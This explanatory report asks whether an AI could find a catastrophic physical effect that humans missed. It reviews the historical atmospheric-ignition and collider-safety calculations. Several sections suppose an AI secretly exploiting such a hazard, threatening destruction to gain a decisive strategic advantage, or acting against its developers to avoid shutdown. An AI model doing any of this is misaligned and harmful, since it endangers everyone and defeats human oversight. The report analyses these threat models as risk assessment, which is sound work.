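# Could an AI discover a catastrophic physical effect that human scientists had missed?

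## Hidden global hazards and what an AI would need to exploit one

A hidden global hazard is a physical effect, unknown to the people who could trigger it, that would do damage on the scale of civilisation or the whole planet. Physicists have carried out formal safety reviews of two kinds of work with a hazard of this size in mind. They reviewed early nuclear tests because some scientists feared that a bomb might set the atmosphere alight, and they have reviewed large particle colliders several times because critics feared that the collisions might create an exotic, destructive form of matter. In both cases the reviewers judged the danger negligible, and so far nothing has contradicted them.

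AI systems have begun to do scientific research, and one with somewhat better physics than ours might notice an effect that human reviewers had overlooked. It might report the effect, trigger it by mistake, or secretly use it. How seriously to take the last possibility depends on the physics, how reliable human reviews are, and what anyone could gain from an effect of that size.

### Invention as an urn

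Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to careful policy.

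Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly the present one, governments cannot reliably stop every small group from doing something terrible, no body can reliably solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would wreck civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. He argues only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

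Bostrom calls a vulnerability type-1 if it makes mass destruction so easy that some malicious individual will carry it out. His example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In a type-2 vulnerability, incentives give either a few powerful actors a reason to commit a devastating act, or a great many people a reason to each do a small amount of damage that is devastating in total.

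The most important category here is Type-0, which covers a technology whose danger nobody sees beforehand and for which the "default outcome when it is discovered is inadvertent civilizational devastation". Bostrom bases his first example on a real mistake. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, whose designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, give or take 2. They assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute, but both did, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Bostrom then imagines a world, "Castle Bravissimo", in which the atmosphere was flammable and this was as easy to overlook as the behaviour of that lithium. The first nuclear test in 1945 then ends all life on Earth.

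Bostrom concedes that the ignition example is not a pure case of inadvertent catastrophe. Had the Manhattan Project's leaders calculated a 1 per cent chance of ignition, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear of a German bomb, and the disaster would then have been partly a failure of coordination. He calls a catastrophe inadvertent only if the key actors would have proceeded even when well coordinated, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. His clearer example is "surprising strangelets", in which a modern collider experiment starts a process that converts the planet into another kind of matter. Existing analyses give this a negligible chance. Bostrom thinks that if it happened anyway, a flaw in the analysis would be a far more likely explanation than bad luck.

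The urn is a loose metaphor, as Bostrom acknowledges. Commenters in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, objected that some white balls make the remaining balls less dangerous (as medicine does for pandemics) and that inventors usually understand the precursors of what they invent. Bostrom suggests giving the balls textures that correlate with their colours, so that someone reaching into the urn gets some clue before drawing one. Such clues could help a careful inventor avoid a black ball, but they could also help a malicious one find it.

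### The physics in plain words

Fusion is the joining of two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one, which releases energy. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they rarely fuse unless they collide very hard. In bulk matter, that requires temperatures like those at the centre of the Sun. A reaction is self-sustaining when it produces enough energy, or enough of whatever triggers it, to keep spreading without further input. Burning wood spreads through heat, and a nuclear chain reaction through neutrons. Either reaction dies out, however violently it began, if it loses heat or neutrons faster than it produces them.

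The speed of that race depends on cross sections. A cross section measures how likely two particles are to react when they meet. Physicists express it as an area, as though one particle were a target of that size, usually in barns (1 barn is 10^-24 square centimetres). The average distance a particle travels before it reacts is 1 divided by the product of the cross section and the number of targets per cubic centimetre. Air at sea level holds about 5 × 10^19 nuclei per cubic centimetre, so a particle with a cross section of one barn would travel about 200 metres before reacting. At a tenth of a barn it would travel 2 kilometres, which gives it ten times the distance in which to lose energy. Cross sections also change with the energy of the collision, and a reviewer has to estimate any that nobody has measured.

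Strangelets are more speculative. The nuclei of ordinary atoms consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), describes a strangelet in *Safety of the LHC* as a hypothetical microscopic lump of matter containing almost equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks. The fear is that a strangelet would be more stable than ordinary matter and would convert whatever it touched into more strange matter. Vacuum decay would be more drastic. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, much as a ball can rest in a hollow halfway down a hill. If some event pushed a small region into a lower-energy state, a bubble of that state would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy ordinary matter as it went.

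None of these effects has been observed, but some are less familiar than others. Atmospheric ignition involves known nuclear reactions, and the uncertainty was about the numbers. Strangelets and vacuum decay involve states of matter or space that nobody has observed, so a reviewer has less to base calculations on.

A hidden hazard can also involve only ordinary science. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But a little oxygen and a hot enough spark would ignite the magnesium, which burns so hot that it strips more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire would spread across the sand. The inhabitants would find this idea absurd until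 they knew a good deal of chemistry, after which starting the fire would be trivial.

### Accident and exploitation

A type-0 vulnerability is an accident. Bostrom stresses in a note that it requires no ill-intentioned actor, only responsible people who go ahead after an ordinary amount of scrutiny. People who fear a scheming AI are usually worried that one actor will learn of an effect nobody else knows about and use it deliberately. People often conflate the two events because the same physical effect could cause either, but their probabilities depend on different things.

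An accident requires somebody to create the triggering conditions unknowingly. Physics experiments are done partly to test conditions where current models may be wrong. For this reason, *Existential risks from fundamental physics research*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, allows for a very small chance of unpredictable harm, though it judges such research very unlikely to be an existential risk. The chance of an accident grows with the number of experiments and with how far their conditions differ from those in nature. An AI could raise that chance without any bad intent by running more experiments faster, or lower it by finding and reporting an error in a safety review.

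An adversary could find a hazard by deliberate search instead of by accident. Nielsen's example is ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. He doesn't think such a form is likely, but he rejects the common argument that it must be impossible because it would otherwise have formed by chance long ago and frozen the oceans. He argues that water molecules can arrange themselves in so many ways that billions of years of random jostling have tried only an infinitesimal fraction of them, whereas an adversary who understood water deeply would go straight to the promising arrangements. More generally, he claims that dangerous new weapons come from searches guided by understanding, and seldom from chance. If he is right, the Earth's long survival is good evidence against effects that nature triggers often, but much weaker evidence against an effect that needs a careful arrangement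 of parts.

### Five conditions for exploitation

An AI could exploit a hidden global hazard only if a single effect met five conditions. These conditions are this report's own analysis and are not taken from the works cited.

1. The laws of physics permit the effect.
2. Somebody could trigger it with attainable energy and materials.
3. Human reviewers have missed it.
4. An AI can find it, by reasoning or by affordable experiment, before humans do.
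5. The AI can use it, or credibly threaten to use it, to its own benefit.

An accident needs only the first three, plus someone unlucky enough to set the effect off. Exploitation needs all five, so the probabilities multiply. With the conditions labelled A to E:

P(all five) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C) × P(E given A, B, C and D)

If five independent conditions each have an even chance of being met, the chance that all five are met is about 3 per cent. If each has a one in ten chance, it is one in 100,000. These figures illustrate how quickly the combined probability shrinks and are not estimates of the actual risk.

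The AI's chance of finding a hazard should be estimated only for hazards that humans missed, which are probably harder to find than most. Suppose, purely for illustration, that human reviewers miss one hazard in ten and that an AI could find half of all hazards. If the AI finds only a tenth of those that humans missed, the share of hazards that humans miss and the AI finds is 1 per cent, rather than the 5 per cent obtained by multiplying the two overall rates. Similarly, a hazard that is easy to trigger is less likely to have stayed hidden, because an effect that takes little energy and common materials has had more opportunities to be noticed.

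Multiplying probabilities can also make the risk look too small, because any scenario looks improbable if it is divided into enough steps. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some Conceptual Highlights from Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, warns that people can easily dismiss a single detailed story about AI in this way, while the real risk is the sum over many different stories. Here, the risk must be summed over all candidate effects. If a thousand independent effects each had a one-in-a-million chance of meeting all five conditions, the chance that at least one did would be about one in a thousand. Nobody knows how many candidates there are, because the relevant ones are by definition undiscovered.

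### What an AI could gain

The fourth and fifth conditions involve two ideas from writing on AI strategy. A capability lead is how far one actor's scientific ability exceeds everyone else's. A decisive strategic advantage, a term Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a position strong enough for one actor to dominate all the others. Sotala argues that an AI could be dangerous without a general lead if it had just the few capabilities that a takeover requires. He also describes a lesser "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths but not necessarily enough to rule afterwards.

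A hidden global hazard is better suited to threatening destruction than to achieving domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, another Effective Altruism Forum entry, notes that domination may be a much higher bar. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn worked through an extreme case in 1960, in a passage that *Air Force Magazine* later reprinted. The device he imagined in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) could kill everyone on Earth and was wired to a computer that would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Kahn rejected it as not controllable enough, even though it looked ideal as a deterrent, because any failure would kill too many people too automatically. Almost everyone he asked agreed. According to a Hudson Institute paper on his work, Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident prone and controllable.

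An effect that consumed the planet would be frightening and might take few resources to trigger, but an AI could not control it and, if it ran on computers on Earth, would perish with everyone else. The AI would also struggle to make a credible threat, because it could not demonstrate the effect and survive, and explaining the physics well enough to be believed would reveal the secret to its rivals. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that still work once they are public, such as nuclear weapons, from covert ones that lose their value when exposed. Pimpale also argues that an option an actor would never use can hardly count as a decisive advantage.

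That is a strong but not conclusive reason to doubt that the fifth condition holds for uncontrollable effects. Kahn thought the superpowers would refuse a doomsday machine mainly because both were fairly content with the world as it was. An AI that expected its developers to shut it down, or that placed no value on its own survival, might reason differently. Bostrom's threshold for devastation would also cover effects that ruin civilisation but spare whoever sets them off, and these would be far more useful to an AI than vacuum decay.

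Pimpale also doubts that an AI would need an unknown effect. An AI that pulls ahead of its rivals will probably reach the dangerous technologies people already foresee before unforeseen ones, and it has reason to take the first option that works. People can foresee such technologies long before they exist, as H. G. Wells did when he described atomic weapons in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one. On this view, the fourth condition is most plausible when the AI's lead is large or the hidden effect is close to known science.

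### Which evidence bears on which condition

No single body of evidence covers all five conditions. The fifth has the least direct evidence because no one has ever secretly held such an effect, so support for it comes mostly from strategic reasoning like Kahn's.

| Kind of evidence | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| Calculations of atmospheric ignition | Whether physics permits one particular effect, and whether a bomb supplies enough energy to trigger it |
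| Cosmic rays and other natural experiments | The same two conditions for particle collisions, since nature produces higher energies than the LHC |
| The failure record of safety arguments | How often reviewers miss something |
| Dangerous effects that scientists discovered late | Whether large hazards exist within reach of ordinary technology, and how long they can go unnoticed |
| Discoveries by current AI systems | Whether an AI can find what experts missed, and whether reasoning is enough without costly experiments |
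| Theoretical models of a scientific lead | Whether the AI gets there before humans do, and whether being first is worth anything |
| Expert estimates | The overall probability, usually without a breakdown into conditions |

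## Calculations of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Edward Teller raised the possibility of atmospheric ignition in the summer of 1942, three years before the first nuclear test, when he and a small group of physicists met with J. Robert Oppenheimer at Berkeley. Hans Bethe, who was also in the group and later headed theory at the Los Alamos laboratory, described the discussion in a 1991 interview, published by the journalist Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The physicists were already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would start fusion in deuterium (heavy hydrogen). Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Fusing two nitrogen nuclei would release a lot of energy, which might heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused as well.

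Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to discuss the problem in person with his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how he took a train from Berkeley to Chicago, and Compton drove him to a holiday house on a lake in Michigan. Compton later recalled that they concluded further experiments were needed to confirm that the air could not undergo a runaway reaction. Compton had won a Nobel Prize for his work on how light scatters off electrons, a process that later became part of the answer to whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

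Meanwhile Bethe sat down and calculated. Nitrogen nuclei carry seven positive charges each, and he found it "incredibly unlikely" that two of them would get close enough to fuse. By his account Teller was quickly convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he came back. Philip Ball's article for Nautilus, *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, adds a 1982 interview in which Bethe said he had not believed the idea "from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. (Ball dates Oppenheimer's trip to July 1943, but Bethe's account and Wiescher and Langanke's both put it in 1942.)

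In Germany that same year, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, raised a cruder version of the question when he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear chain reaction was certain to stop. He did not get a clear answer. Speer later wrote that Hitler disliked the idea that the Earth might become a glowing star under his rule. Germany never seriously pursued a bomb, but according to Nautilus, that was because its physicists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war, not because of this danger.

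### The "three in a million" threshold

Popular accounts often include the claim that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, based on an interview with Compton. According to Buck, the calculations put the chance slightly below his limit, so the work continued.

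The number has changed in the retelling. Nautilus gives three in one million, as a limit that Compton set and not an estimate of the risk. Horgan reports slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller. Ball doubts how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

Bethe rejected the figure. He wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He told Horgan that Compton had kept worrying because he never saw Bethe's calculations or the better ones that came later. At Trinity, the first nuclear test, in July 1945, Bethe feared that the bomb would fizzle, and it never occurred to him that the air might catch fire.

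He was recalling this almost fifty years later and hoped the interview would help end the story, so his certainty may owe something to hindsight. Other people seem to have been a little less sure. Enrico Fermi took bets before the test on whether the atmosphere would ignite, though only as a joke to relieve the tension. James Conant, a senior administrator of the bomb project, wrote that when the flash lasted much longer than he expected, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had ignited. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air. But he added that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists' conclusions then depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time and had a reason to make it sound safe by comparison, but he had a point.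 Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Wiescher and Langanke say that physicists therefore could not yet rule out ignition.

The three-in-a-million figure is therefore poor evidence of what anyone calculated. The main surviving calculation compares two rates of energy flow and gives no probability.

### The 1946 report

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up that calculation in August 1946, a year after Trinity, in a secret Los Alamos report called *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually known as LA-602. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, so it is unclear how closely the 1946 argument matches the one that reassured people before the test.

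The three authors compared how fast a newly heated region of air would lose energy with how fast it would gain energy from fusion. They called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

If the ratio is above 1, the region cools and the reaction dies out. If it is below 1, the region heats itself and the air around it, and the reaction spreads. If air has an ignition temperature, it is the temperature at which the ratio equals 1.

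The physicists knew little about several of the processes involved, so they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever they were in doubt. They therefore calculated an upper limit on the energy gain rather than a best estimate.

Nitrogen makes up most of the air and is also its most dangerous ingredient, because the nuclei of oxygen, carbon and the rare gases are more stable and would release comparatively little energy. Two nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" treats the reaction that produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) as the most worrying, and puts its energy release at 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts). An atom burning in an ordinary fire releases a few electronvolts. Some of the other reactions release less than 17.7 MeV, but the paper assumes that every reaction yields the full amount.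 It leaves out the complete merger of the two nuclei into one, because such mergers are rare and give off gamma rays, which would not help the reaction to spread.

The authors had no measurement of the fusion cross section, so they used the geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns, as though every collision in which two nuclei touched led to fusion. In one calculation they kept the cross section at 2 barns for all collisions, however slow. This is very pessimistic, since slow nuclei nearly always repel each other before they touch. In the other they reduced it for collisions below about 8.6 MeV, the energy that two nitrogen nuclei need to overcome their repulsion, using George Gamow's formula for the small chance that nuclei will tunnel through the repulsive barrier anyway.

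The energy gain then follows from a short formula:

gain per nucleus = ½ × n × σ × v × Q

Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre (4 × 10^19), σ is the cross section, v is the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and Q is the energy per reaction. The formula includes a factor of one half because each reaction uses up two nuclei. Physicists often express temperature as an energy, and a temperature of 10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees. At that temperature v is about 6 per cent of the speed of light, and the formula gives a gain of about 1.3 MeV per nucleus per microsecond.

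Heated air loses energy through its electrons. Particles of similar mass exchange energy efficiently, so the products of fusion first heat the other nuclei and heat the much lighter electrons more slowly. When a fast electron swerves past a nucleus, it emits an X-ray, a process called bremsstrahlung, or braking radiation. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy leaves the heated region. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calculates the rate of loss by finding the temperature at which electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it from the nuclei.

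The same loss of radiation does not stop fusion in stars because, as Wiescher and Langanke explain, a star's interior is opaque, and radiation from the centre of the Sun takes millions of years to escape. The nuclei, electrons and radiation inside a star can therefore reach a single temperature, unlike those in a patch of hot air.

The energy loss was greater than the gain at every temperature, by a factor of thousands at the lower temperatures. But this safety factor fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. The paper called this decline the "only disquieting feature" of the result.

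A ratio of 1.6 may sound like a narrow escape, but it is enough to stop the reaction. At 10 MeV the average nucleus has 15 MeV of energy of its own. In one microsecond it gains 1.3 MeV from fusion, and at a safety factor of 1.6 it loses 2.1 MeV to radiation. It is left with about 14.2 MeV, so the air is now slightly cooler. Cooling reduces fusion more than it reduces radiation, so the safety factor rises and the air goes on cooling. With a safety factor of 0.8, the nucleus would have lost only about 1.1 MeV in that microsecond and ended up hotter than it began. (This example leaves out the energy stored in the electrons, which would slow the cooling but not reverse it.)

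A bomb would also have to heat a large enough volume of air. An alpha particle from the nitrogen reaction travels about 57 metres through air, so a much smaller ball of hot air would lose most of its energy to the cold air around it. A ball with a radius of 57 metres contains about 4 × 10^31 nuclei. Giving each of them 15 MeV would take the energy of roughly 22,000 megatons of TNT, about a million times the yield of the Trinity bomb. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also estimates that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would be available for this, which raises the required yield to about a hundred million times Trinity's.

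They were less comfortable about hydrogen bombs, which turn less of their energy into radiation. They also considered a different nitrogen reaction, which produces oxygen and carbon nuclei. These carry more charge than alpha particles and stop sooner, so a ball of air with a radius of only 7 metres might be large enough. Its volume would be about 1,400 cubic metres, which is probably why the report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, refers to bombs with a volume "greater than 1,000 cubic meters".

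By the same arithmetic, the nuclei in this smaller ball would need about 40 megatons of energy. The Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb in 1961, so the main obstacle was concentrating the energy in so little air. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a nuclear explosion heats the atmosphere to only a few million degrees, and 10 MeV corresponds to a temperature more than ten thousand times higher. The oxygen-carbon reaction also releases less energy than the one with magnesium, so its safety factor is higher.

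**Compton scattering.** Suppose someone did build a bomb large enough to heat a huge ball of air. X-rays escape directly from a small ball, but in a large one they collide with hot electrons on the way out and, on average, take energy from them. This is the reverse of the scattering Compton was famous for, and it makes a larger burning region lose energy faster. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimated that this extra loss would stop the reaction before it had spread far compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

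They also checked whether hydrogen might change the answer. Air normally contains little hydrogen, but an explosion over the ocean could throw up clouds of steam. They estimated the cross section for a hydrogen nucleus hitting a nitrogen nucleus at no more than about 1 barn, so these reactions would add little to a calculation that already assumed 2 barns for nitrogen.

The report's conclusion is less confident than its abstract. It says that its arguments make it "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spreading is even less likely. But it leaves open a "distant possibility" that "some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself. It also warns that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres could still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory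 experimental foundations", the report calls further work highly desirable. An official history written the following year is less guarded, describing the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere as "assured by science and common sense".

### Underwater tests and the missing measurements

In March 1946, five months before the date of LA-602, Percy Bridgman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on matter at high pressure, wrote to Bethe about a planned underwater test that he worried might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but argued that even the best human mind "has not imagination enough to envisage what might happen" far outside what was already known, and that the case for running even a slight risk of such a disaster looked weak. He also feared that the public might turn against scientific freedom altogether if it later learned that physicists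 had relied on flimsy evidence.

Los Alamos forwarded Bridgman's views to General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, but there is little sign that they changed the tests. That same month, Bethe published "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bridgman was right that water is a separate problem. It is much denser than air and contains far more hydrogen, and Wiescher and Langanke say that both differences reduced the estimated safety margin. Scientists also considered whether the oxygen nuclei in seawater might fuse.

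By the early 1950s the United States was preparing bombs up to a thousand times more powerful than Trinity, and LA-602 still relied on a cross section that nobody had measured. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure it, along with the cross section for two oxygen nuclei. Because of secrecy, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted these measurements.

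"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) assumed that the fusion cross section equaled the geometric size of the nuclei, 2 barns. This was the largest uncertainty in the calculation, and the true value turned out to be smaller. Later measurements suggest that it probably never exceeds 1 barn. The energy gain is proportional to the cross section, so halving the assumed value would double the minimum safety factor from 1.6 to 3.2. The margin is much larger at the temperatures that bombs actually produce in air, because the nuclei collide with far too little energy to overcome their repulsion and hardly ever fuse.

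Meanwhile, bomb designers were finding it difficult to start fusion on purpose. In 1942, the physicists at Berkeley had thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium quite easily. Bethe told Horgan that this turned out to be very difficult, even though deuterium nuclei each carry a single charge and fuse far more readily than nitrogen nuclei. The group had erred by expecting too much fusion.

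### Dudley's alarm and the Livermore calculations

LA-602 stayed secret until February 1973. In November 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He retold Buck's story, warned that nuclear explosions might still set the atmosphere on fire, and called for someone to redo the calculations on a modern computer. Bethe replied in the same magazine in 1976 and called the claim nonsense. He agreed with Dudley that there must never be a nuclear war, but thought there were enough good reasons for that without adding a false one.

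Dudley's demand for a new calculation was reasonable, although he was not a strong critic and his article contained some odd physics, including a discussion of "aether energy". The government asked the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory to respond, and its director set out the results in a letter, Batzel (1975), *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*.

The laboratory's computer model simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air, with all the energy released in a small fraction of a microsecond. For fast collisions between nitrogen nuclei, the physicists assumed a cross section five times the geometric one. They also kept it at 1 barn down to very low energies, where real nuclei almost never fuse. For every other reaction, they used cross sections ten to a thousand times larger than the measured ones. Even so, the air cooled rapidly by radiation, and the reactions stopped after producing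 less than 2.5 per cent of the explosion's energy.

Researchers modelled a 500-megaton explosion in a sea with over a hundred times the real concentration of deuterium. Fusion added 0.006 per cent to the energy of the explosion before it stopped. According to Batzel, the added energy would have been about 20,000 times smaller at the real concentration. The reaction also did not spread when they modelled a sea of pure heavy water.

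Another of Batzel's arguments does not depend on the cross section of nitrogen. If every nitrogen nucleus in a volume of air fused, and the energy stayed in that volume until the matter and the radiation reached the same temperature, that temperature would be below 1.5 keV (thousand electronvolts), or about 17 million degrees. It would be this low because over 99 per cent of the energy would be radiation. Nitrogen nuclei hardly ever fuse at that temperature, so even if the air had burned completely, it could not have stayed hot enough to sustain the reaction in that way.

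The physicists also tested a proposal by their colleague McNally that fast particles could spread a chain reaction without heating the air as a whole. They found that the particles slow down too quickly and that side reactions absorb them. Measured cross sections for two steps in the chain McNally considered most dangerous were also more than ten times too small to sustain it.

### What it would take to ignite an ocean

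Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a more general analysis in 1979. Earlier reviewers had mostly picked a reaction and shown that it would die out. In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, Weaver and Wood worked out the conditions necessary for any nuclear detonation to travel an unlimited distance through a flat layer of gas or liquid. They considered detonations in which the matter and radiation are at similar temperatures and others in which the matter is far hotter, and they included the effect of fusion chain reactions. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear detonation "under any circumstances".

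They also used the necessary conditions to describe an imaginary ocean that would burn. It would need about twenty times as much deuterium as the real one, or one atom for every 300 of hydrogen instead of one for every 6,000. It would also need an initial explosion of about 20 million megatons, which they called "fantastic" and which is 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. This does not contradict the earlier model in which pure heavy water failed to burn, because the explosion in that model was 40,000 times smaller.

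Energy releases of this size occur in nature. The asteroid impact that helped kill off the dinosaurs released roughly 120 million megatons, six times as much as the imaginary ocean would need. But the real ocean does not contain enough deuterium to burn.

Nearly everyone who did these calculations worked for a weapons laboratory, so a sceptic could reasonably object that they had an interest in the answer. Secrecy made this worse, since independent physicists could not examine LA-602 for 27 years. Bethe is a partial exception, because although he had worked on both atomic and hydrogen bombs, he thought the hydrogen bomb "a terrible thing" and still considered ignition impossible. The measured cross sections are stronger evidence than anyone's independence, because other laboratories can repeat the measurements.

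### Processes that nobody has named

A pessimistic upper limit suits a question like this one because the true value need not be known. LA-602 required only that the cross section of nitrogen be not much larger than 2 barns. At the most dangerous temperature, the cross section would have had to exceed about 3.2 barns before energy gain overtook energy loss, and even then a bomb would have had to heat a large enough volume of air to that temperature.

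The geometric size of a nucleus is not an absolute limit, however, because some nuclei absorb slow neutrons as though they were thousands of times larger. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" was therefore right to ask for measurements. The designers of Castle Bravo later relied on an untested assumption about a nuclear reaction, and it proved badly wrong.

Every later improvement in the science increased the calculated margin of safety. A human or AI with much better physics in 1946 would have found the atmosphere safer than LA-602 suggested, and would have had no hidden hazard to exploit. This is partly because LA-602 used assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger, so more accurate numbers were likely to be reassuring. A review based on best guesses lacks this protection, and a better scientist might find that it had overestimated or underestimated the danger.

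A more basic limitation of the method is that a reviewer can put an upper limit on a reaction only after somebody has thought of it. LA-602 covered the nitrogen reactions, the hydrogen in steam and the further reactions of the products, but it could not include any calculation for an unidentified "less simple mode of burning". The Livermore physicists could rule out McNally's chain with measured cross sections and a computer, but only after somebody had proposed it. Weaver and Wood went further by covering a whole class of processes at once, though only nuclear detonations of the kinds they had defined.

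None of these calculations, therefore, refuted Bridgman's objection about the limits of imagination, even though he was wrong about the sea. The official history partly accepted the objection, acknowledging that a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth remained, but cited the general stability of matter in the universe as reassurance. Batzel similarly argued that stars have had billions of years to burn nitrogen at high temperatures, and astronomers have never seen the effects that unusually large cross sections would produce. Such evidence doesn't require a list of every possible reaction, but it applies only where conditions in nature are close enough to those of the experiment.

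## What cosmic rays show about collider safety

Cosmic rays are atomic nuclei, mostly single protons, that arrive from space at close to the speed of light. A few carry far more energy than any accelerator can give a particle, and they have been striking planets, stars and one another for billions of years. If a high-energy collision could destroy a planet, a natural one should have done so somewhere already. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, call this the cosmic-ray argument. A reviewer who relies on it only needs to show that nature has produced the same conditions many times without disaster. The reviewer doesn't need to calculate how the feared process works, which is what Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did for burning nitrogen.

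Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used the argument in 1983, prompted by plans for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. In 1999, with the machine nearly ready and some of the public alarmed, Brookhaven's director asked Jaffe, Busza and two other physicists to assess the disaster scenarios. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they quickly dismissed black holes, because gravity at RHIC would be far too weak to form one, and focused mostly on strangelets.

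They also thought that some of the alarm came from confusing total energy with concentrated energy. A gold-gold collision at RHIC would have more total energy than a collision in any earlier accelerator, but far less than a bat hitting a fastball. An exotic effect would need the energy packed into a tiny volume, and earlier machines that collided single protons or electrons had already concentrated energy more than RHIC would. RHIC would differ by colliding hundreds of quarks at once.

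### Vacuum decay

Some critics feared that a collision at RHIC might trigger vacuum decay. Jaffe and colleagues said that theory strongly suggested vacuum decay would take much more concentrated energy than RHIC could supply. But they admitted that theory alone could not give a compelling limit, so they turned to counting the cosmic-ray collisions that had already happened in nature.

Because a bubble of lower-energy space would spread at close to the speed of light, any that formed within our past light cone (all the places and times from which light could have reached us by now) would have destroyed us already. Hut and Rees estimated how many cosmic-ray collisions have taken place in that region. In the updated version of their estimate, iron nuclei have collided with each other at RHIC's energy or above about 10^47 times. RHIC's operators planned about 2 × 10^11 collisions over ten years.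 If 10^47 collisions have caused no disaster, the chance per collision is unlikely to be much above 1 in 10^47, and the chance for RHIC's whole programme is at most about

2 × 10^11 ÷ 10^47 = 2 × 10^-36

RHIC uses gold, and cosmic rays contain only about one nucleus as heavy as gold for every 100,000 of iron. Both nuclei in a collision have to be heavy, so the number of natural collisions falls by a factor of 10^10 and the limit rises to 2 × 10^-26. Nobody had measured the abundance of such heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy, so the reviewers extrapolated from lower energies. Even a billionfold error would leave the limit at around 10^-17.

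For protons, the evidence covers much higher energies. Hut and Rees concluded that protons have often collided in space with a combined energy above 10^8 TeV (trillion electronvolts), whereas the LHC was designed for 14 TeV.

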